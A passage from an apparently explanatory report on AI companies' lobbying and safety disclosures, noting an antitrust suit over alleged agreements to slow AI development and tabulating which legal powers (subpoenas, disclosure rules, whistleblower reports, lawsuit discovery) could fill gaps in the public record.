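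An antitrust suit filed in September makes almost the opposite accusation, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company illegally agreed to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The case could reveal messages between the companies about the calls to slow down, and whether any of them expected to act on those calls.

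### Which power could fill which gap

| Gap in the record | Power that could fill it | Who holds it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side a company took on a federal bill, and what wording it wanted | A lobbying report with a position field and copies of proposed text | Congress | Needs a new law; requests made by phone would escape it |
| Who funds a dark money group | A donor disclosure law | Congress to pass it, the Federal Election Commission to enforce it | Free-speech challenges; donors who bar election use may be exempt |
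| What a company pays to trade associations and nonprofits | An SEC disclosure rule or a shareholder proposal | The SEC; shareholders | Congress has blocked the rule; the SEC may end the right to make proposals |
| Which member asked an association to oppose a bill | A subpoena to the association | Legislative committees | The majority must want to use it; enforcement is slow |
| What the people who chose a position said in private | A subpoena for all messages about one bill | Legislative committees | The same, and the committee may publish selectively |
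| Safety problems that contradict what a company tells lawmakers | Whistleblower reports | Safety staff, reporting to an attorney general or the EU's AI Office | The report must concern a serious danger or a breach of law, and usually stays confidential |
| Safety problems that contradict what a company tells customers | Demands for documents and testimony | The FTC and state attorneys general | Consumer protection law doesn't clearly cover lobbying |
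| What executives knew about catastrophic risk | Document requests in the nonprofits' lawsuit | The plaintiffs, with the court's backing | The case must survive, and judges may seal the documents |
| Whether developers meant their calls to slow down | Document requests in the antitrust lawsuit | The plaintiffs, with the court's backing | The same |
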